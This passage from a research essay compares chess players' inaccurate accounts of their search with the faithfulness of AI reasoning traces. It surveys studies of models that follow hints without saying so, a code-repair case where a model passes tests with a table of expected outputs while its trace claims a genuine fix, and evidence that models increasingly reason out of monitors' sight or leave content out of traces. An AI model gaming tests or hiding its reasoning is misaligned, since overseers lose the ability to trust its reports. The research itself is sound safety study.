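- Sufficiency means that the trace largely settles the answer. In formal terms, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer given the trace, is low. Four equally likely options have an uncertainty of 2 bits. If the trace makes one of them 97% likely and leaves 1% for each of the others, about 0.24 bits remain.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already reveals about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. An unmentioned hint that changes the answer violates this.
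- Necessity means that the model uses the trace, so that changing the trace would change the answer.

A trace can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model decides on an answer from the prompt and then writes a persuasive argument for it, a reader may be able to infer the answer from the trace, but the model didn't need the trace to reach it. Completeness can also be too strict a requirement. A trace might end by naming the correct chemical without saying whether it was option B or C, so the model would have to get the letter directly from the prompt. The trace would then be incomplete even though it left out none of the reasoning.

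Jia and colleagues estimate these properties without planting a hint. In one approach, they prevent the model from using either the prompt or the trace when it answers, and measure how much its answer probabilities change. In another, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the internal representation of each token, then compare the totals for the prompt and the trace.

The estimates were checked against a hint test with two models. Among responses that a hint had changed, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures correctly ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but the necessity measure based on blocking the trace ranked it as less faithful. This is weak evidence for the measures that succeeded, because with only two models a meaningless measure would get the order right half the time.

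The training experiments are more informative. Jia and colleagues gave a small model arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. When the researchers changed the training so that only the tokens in the trace directly shaped the model's updates, the model mentioned the hints in its traces far more often.

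The researchers trained a larger model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints. As training went on, it disclosed the influence of wrong hints less often in tests. With the altered method, disclosure stayed high, although the model followed wrong hints about as often. So a model can learn to use information without disclosing it, even when nobody rewards it for concealment.

Activations may also help identify individual unfaithful traces. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on how activations change across a model's layers and through a trace. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 0.74 over five sets of examples (guessing would give 0.5). On Qwen3's traces, a language model that judged only the text averaged about 0.58. The classifier learned from traces already labelled faithful or unfaithful,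 so any errors in those labels make its score less reliable.

### Models that play chess and explain their moves

Chess-playing language models allow a closer comparison with the human experiments, because researchers can set a model's written reasons beside its move and check the move with a chess engine. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) judges explanations by whether they recommend a strong move, support it with sound variations and read coherently. An explanation could meet all three standards and still be unfaithful, meaning that the model chose the move in some other way.

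In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) asked whether an explanation contains enough specific reasoning to identify the move it supports. Language models proposed and explained moves for 200 endgame puzzles. Parfenova removed explicit mentions of the move from GPT-4.1-mini's explanations, then asked a second model to infer the move from the board and the remaining text. For 50 of the puzzles, Parfenova also gave the second model the board alone or the full explanation.

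| What the second model saw | Llama-3.3-70B recovered the move | Qwen3-32B recovered the move |
|---|---|---|
| Board only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Board and explanation without the move | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Board and full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

Most of the useful information was evidently in the name of the move. The rest of the explanation added so little that the difference could be due to chance. But the second models often failed to name any move, and a stronger player might have learned more from the same text.

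An explanation can still affect a model's choice without containing a good reason for it. Parfenova had Qwen2.5-32B rank every legal move, with and without an explanation written for a different puzzle. The irrelevant text lowered the correct move's rank. With brief explanations, the share of puzzles in which that move ranked among the top three fell from 42% to 26%.

Familiar chess ideas had a similarly mixed effect. When GPT-4.1-mini's explanation of a move in a pawn ending mentioned a standard idea for that kind of ending, such as promoting a pawn, the second model inferred the move 55% of the time, compared with 26% otherwise. The moves themselves were hardly better, matching the solution 14% of the time instead of 11%. This recalls Saariluoma's point that a recognized pattern organizes a player's thinking whether or not it leads to the best move. The models' poor play limits the comparison.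 GPT-4.1-mini found the solution only about 8% of the time, and about half its moves were illegal. Parfenova also notes that the tests do not show what caused a model to choose its move.

Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied a model that played much better. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on different chess data, then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers. One version had learned mainly to name the best move immediately, and another mainly to write out the best line of play for four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately.

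The version trained on single moves ended up playing slightly better than the version trained on lines of play. Its legal moves averaged 0.82, compared with 0.75, on a scale where 1 is the best legal move and 0 the worst. But its written reasoning no longer matched its moves. In one trace, it wrote about moving the king to f2 and then about activating the rooks, but it played a pawn from b2 to b3, a move it hadn't mentioned. A judge model rated each version's reasoning out of 10, combining faithfulness with two other qualities. During reinforcement learning, the rating fell from 5.0 to 2.2 for the version trained on single moves and stayed at about 5 for the version trained on lines of play.

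The reward depended on the answer, not the reasons, so the single-move version could improve its play without improving its explanations. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had strong chess ability in its internal computation but was poor at putting that ability into words. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) provides similar evidence from a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. When Kshirsagar replaced the vectors with random noise, the model made legal moves about as often as before.

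The pawn move is stronger evidence of a gap between the written steps and the answer than anything in the 2008 eye-tracking experiment. The trace contains no reason for the move, whereas the players' gaze was compatible with a sincere search for a shorter win. A match between a model's trace and its move proves much less than a mismatch does. The judge used by Dionisopoulos and colleagues compared only the text with the move, so it could not distinguish a line of play that led the model to its choice from a justification for a move it would have made anyway.

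## How far the chess finding applies to AI reasoning traces

The argument that chess experts' reports don't match their eye movements has four parts, and studies of reasoning models usually have only some of them.

| Part | Chess experiment | Studies of reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of searching | Players said they had looked for a shorter win | Traces contain phrases such as "let me try another way", usually followed by an attempt |
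| Independent measurement | Looking time on seven squares | Probes, forced early answers and altered steps |
| Familiar plan | The smothered mate, which strong players notice first | Usually the model's first answer, whether or not it comes from a familiar pattern |
| Better answer within reach | Every player solved the one-solution problem | Rarely tested |

A trace reveals more about a search than the players' reports did, because it usually includes the alternatives the model tried. A probe is also more specific than an eye tracker, since it predicts an answer rather than recording where someone is looking. But a probe that predicts answer A with 95% confidence does not show that the model has stopped considering B. Similarly, a chess player who has found a forced win should favour it while looking for a better one.

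The comparison is weakest in the last two rows. A model's first answer to a mathematics problem may be a mistake unrelated to familiarity. When a model keeps a wrong answer, researchers seldom know whether it could have found the right one.

### What writing does for a model

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search in which the next step and the decision to stop depend on what has already been found. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing each token. If it writes down a partial result, it can start the next round of computation from there. The paper cites a proof that, for an input of length n, an idealized model allowed to write t(n) tokens can carry out any computation that takes t(n) steps on a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a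 computer.

A chess player's search would usually go on without the player's remark about it. But when a model writes "let me look for a shorter way", that sentence becomes input to the lines that follow and makes an attempt more likely, so it may help start a search.

The proof shows what written steps make possible, but it doesn't show what the steps in a particular trace do. Large models answer many recall questions without written steps, and their traces on those questions are more like a chess player's commentary. On problems that need more sequential work than the model's layers allow, the model has to do some of the computation in the text, so the chess comparison fits less well.

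### Training and repeated runs

Developers train models in ways that change their reasoning traces, whereas nobody had trained the chess players in how to describe their thinking. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes for concern. A developer may penalize a model when a monitor objects to its trace, or accidentally let the trace affect the answer's grade. Even if the developer grades only the answer, training can alter the trace because the same network writes both.

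Jia and colleagues studied an example in which models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward if it passed visible tests. A model could earn the reward by writing a table of the tests' expected results, while its trace described a genuine analysis of the fault. The chess players probably made an honest mistake about their search, but a trace like this could be a habit that training rewarded. We don't have to suppose that the model was either sincere or lying.

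Models are easier to test repeatedly than chess players. If a model receives each version of a problem in a fresh conversation, nothing carries over between versions, so researchers don't need a separate comparison group like the one in the chess experiment. They can also stop a trace just after the familiar answer appears and continue it 50 times from that point, whereas each of the five players had only one first attempt at the original position. However, 50 runs of one model are not equivalent to 50 players, because the runs share the same learned parameters and a quirk of that model could appear in all of them.

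### Attention weights as a stand-in for gaze

Language models have a component called attention, and its name invites a comparison with gaze. As a model processes a token, it gathers information from earlier tokens, and an attention weight is the share that each one receives. The model first gives every earlier token j a score s_j for how well it matches what the current token needs, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

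α_j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_i)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. One could treat these weights like looking times, with two-thirds of the model's attention on the first token.

One difficulty is that a person's eyes rest on one place at a time, while a model has many sets of attention weights at once. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 16 layers of 32 attention heads, each with its own weights, which makes 512 sets for each token.

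It is also unclear how much the attention weights explain. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared them with other measures of which words mattered, such as how much the output changed when a word was removed. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text word by word, the rank correlation between the weights and the output's sensitivity to each word was about 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a simpler network that encoded each word separately, it was about 0.65.

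The difference probably arises because a recurrent network's record of each word already contains information about the words around it. A large weight on one word can therefore bring in information from its neighbours, much as a chess expert looking at f7 can take in h6.

Jain and Wallace also searched for different weights that would leave the output unchanged. In one negative review, the network had given a large weight to the word "waste". They could move most of that weight to "was" and get almost the same prediction. The two words could not both be mainly responsible, so they concluded that the weights were a poor guide to why the network had judged the review negative.

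Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to this second argument. The alternative weights had been imposed on a finished network, one review at a time, and the network would not have computed them on its own. Another possible explanation also does not make the original one worthless. They showed that attention hardly mattered on some tasks. In sorting news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights (1 is a perfect score). Such tasks therefore cannot settle the dispute.

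Wiegreffe and Pinter also transferred the weights to a simpler network that handled each word on its own. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with alternative weights that they had trained a network to produce. The learned weights evidently contained information about which words were useful. But on medical records of anemia, the alternative weights did just as well, scoring 0.932 against 0.931 for the learned weights.

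Later work on the transformers behind current language models has not shown raw attention weights to be a reliable guide. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention weights that four small models gave to punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" by 16% to 24%. This had no effect on two models, had a mixed effect on another, and may have harmed the fourth. However, adding commas at natural breaks in a sentence improved the models' predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information they have accumulated, not the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is limited, since they ran the intervention only twice on two of the models and checked the change in weights only over short distances.

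Selected attention heads may be more informative than an average over all of them. Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Anchors*, 2025) looked for sentences in a trace that had an unusually large influence on what followed. One of their three methods used "receiver heads", which keep attending to a few sentences, often from much earlier in the trace (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026). The three methods agreed surprisingly well. But a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it receives, which makes the readings harder to interpret.

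Researchers can check whether highly attended sentences matter by removing them. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests rankings this way, removing the top-ranked parts of a trace and measuring how much the probability of the later text falls. In chess, the equivalent would be to cover the squares a player had looked at most and see whether they could still find their plan.

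*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internal workings, calls such interventions the gold standard for locating causes, though they need a lot of computing. They can also mislead, since blocking a model's attention to part of its input puts the model in a condition it never encountered in training. Jia and colleagues found another problem with their measure of how much the prompt influences the answer without passing through the trace. When a model was already nearly certain of its answer, the measure depended strongly on how certain it was.

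A probe is therefore a closer match to the eye tracker than attention weights are. But a probe may detect information that the model never uses, so researchers need to intervene on that information to find out whether it affects the answer.

### What a trace is good for

Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning traces are not explanations. Many traces support this view because they leave out hints the model used or include steps it didn't use. A reader who takes a trace as a full account of why the model gave its answer will sometimes be wrong, and may be unable to tell when.

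Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, propose a more limited use for reasoning traces. They recommend monitoring them for signs that a model intends to misbehave, alongside other safety methods. They accept that this will miss some misbehaviour and warn that developers could lose this source of evidence through their design choices.

These positions are compatible because a trace can help predict behavior without fully explaining it. If a chess player says "I have a smothered mate, but I'm looking for something shorter", a listener can probably predict the answer but still not know why the player missed the mate in three. Similarly, a monitor may need only one revealing sentence to catch a model planning something harmful.

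Emmons and colleagues added in 2025 that traces are more informative when a model cannot do the task without them. This fits the argument from computation, since a model that has to write down its intermediate results is less able to omit them. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that necessity is not enough for monitoring to work, and that researchers should treat necessity as a matter of degree. The paper also distinguishes the steps a model took from the influences that led it to take them.

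Suppose a model has to write out a long calculation to estimate the cost of a building, and a remark in the prompt leads it to assume cheap materials. A monitor can follow every line of the calculation, but the remark may never appear in the trace. Similarly, a chess player could name every move they considered without knowing why they didn't consider the queen's move to h6.

### Monitoring in late 2026

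The conditions that make traces useful are getting weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening in frontier models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

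According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models could solve much harder mathematics problems than earlier ones without writing out their working. They were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up in very long traces. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a harmful act is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

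OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) investigates the causes of these changes. Models get better at reasoning without a trace when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make it easier for a model to control its traces. OpenAI calls the abilities to reason without a trace and to control one imperfect proxies for monitorability, but it expects traces to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. The company had been more reassuring in March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

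draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more without writing. There is also a dispute about openness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist was among the authors of a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

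If models come to do more of their work without writing it down, their traces will become more like the chess players' remarks, because more of the text will accompany computation that could have happened without it. The chess finding may therefore apply better to future models than to those that depended heavily on written steps.

Training can also make traces more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe rewarding traces for how much information they give about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less revealing. It also made traces more relevant to the final answer in models whose traces had not been degraded.

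### A paired-problem test for models

A direct test would give models both kinds of problem that the chess researchers used. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue in general for judging a model's answers to related inputs together, because each answer can look reasonable on its own. The familiar solution to a two-solution problem is one such answer.

The better solution is the same in both versions, so a model that reliably finds the best answer should satisfy the following condition, which Pres and colleagues call an invariance:

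f(g(x)) = f(x)

Here x is the two-solution problem, g is the change that disables the familiar solution, and f is the model's answer.

Luchins's water-jug problems could be adapted to make a solution familiar to a model. The prompt could give several worked examples that all use B − A − 2C, then ask for the shortest solution to a problem that can be solved with either that formula or a shorter one. Researchers could control familiarity by varying the number of examples from none to 40, whereas the chess researchers had to judge it for themselves. The original jug problems are too easy and too well known, so the test would need new puzzles with the same structure and a program to confirm which solution is shortest.

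The size of the effect is the success rate on the one-solution puzzles minus the rate on the two-solution puzzles. If a model finds the better solution 90% of the time when it is the only one and 30% of the time when the familiar one also works, the effect is 60 percentage points. Each puzzle should also have a third version, with an equally small change that leaves both solutions working. If success rises there too, the change of wording may be responsible. The test should use many puzzles, because results from hundreds of runs on one puzzle could reflect a peculiarity of that puzzle.

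Researchers would then need to find out whether the model searches poorly or just stops too soon. They could interrupt each two-solution trace when the familiar solution first appears, and each one-solution trace when the model rejects that solution, then make the model search for another 1,000 tokens. Suppose it finds the better solution in 60% of the one-solution runs. A rate of 55% in the two-solution runs would suggest that the model normally stops too soon. A rate of 10% would suggest that the familiar solution interferes with the search.

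During those 1,000 tokens, the researchers would record, for each sentence, what the model writes and what probes detect. This avoids the main timing problem in the chess recordings. One probe should estimate which answer the model favours, and another should detect the key step of the better solution. The second probe is important because a model that already has a valid answer may well favour it throughout a genuine search. The researchers should train both probes on other puzzles and check that they aren't just detecting which version of the problem the model received.

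Researchers could also intervene in a trace in ways that would be difficult with a chess player. After the familiar solution appears, they could add a sentence that mentions an object needed for the better solution, without saying how to use it, and compare its effect with that of a sentence about an irrelevant object. Mentioning the needed object corresponds to drawing a player's eyes to h6. They could also delete the sentence announcing a search and see whether the rest of the trace changes.

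A model would most closely match Bilalić and colleagues' account if it wrote that it was looking for a shorter solution but mostly produced variations of the familiar one. The second probe would detect little sign of the better solution. The model would improve little with extra tokens but a lot if the right object were mentioned. It would also have to solve the one-solution version.

If the model failed both versions, that would count against the parallel, because it would suggest that the model couldn't find the better solution. A trace full of new ideas that the probes also detect would count against it too, because the model would have really searched and failed. If the model writes out the better solution and then rejects it, its error is closer to that of the opening specialists, who thought of the right plan but misjudged it.

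The probe might also detect the better solution when it does not appear in the trace, and an intervention might show that this information affects what the model does next. This result would have no equivalent in the chess study, and it would be much stronger evidence of a gap between a report and a process than the gaze of five players.
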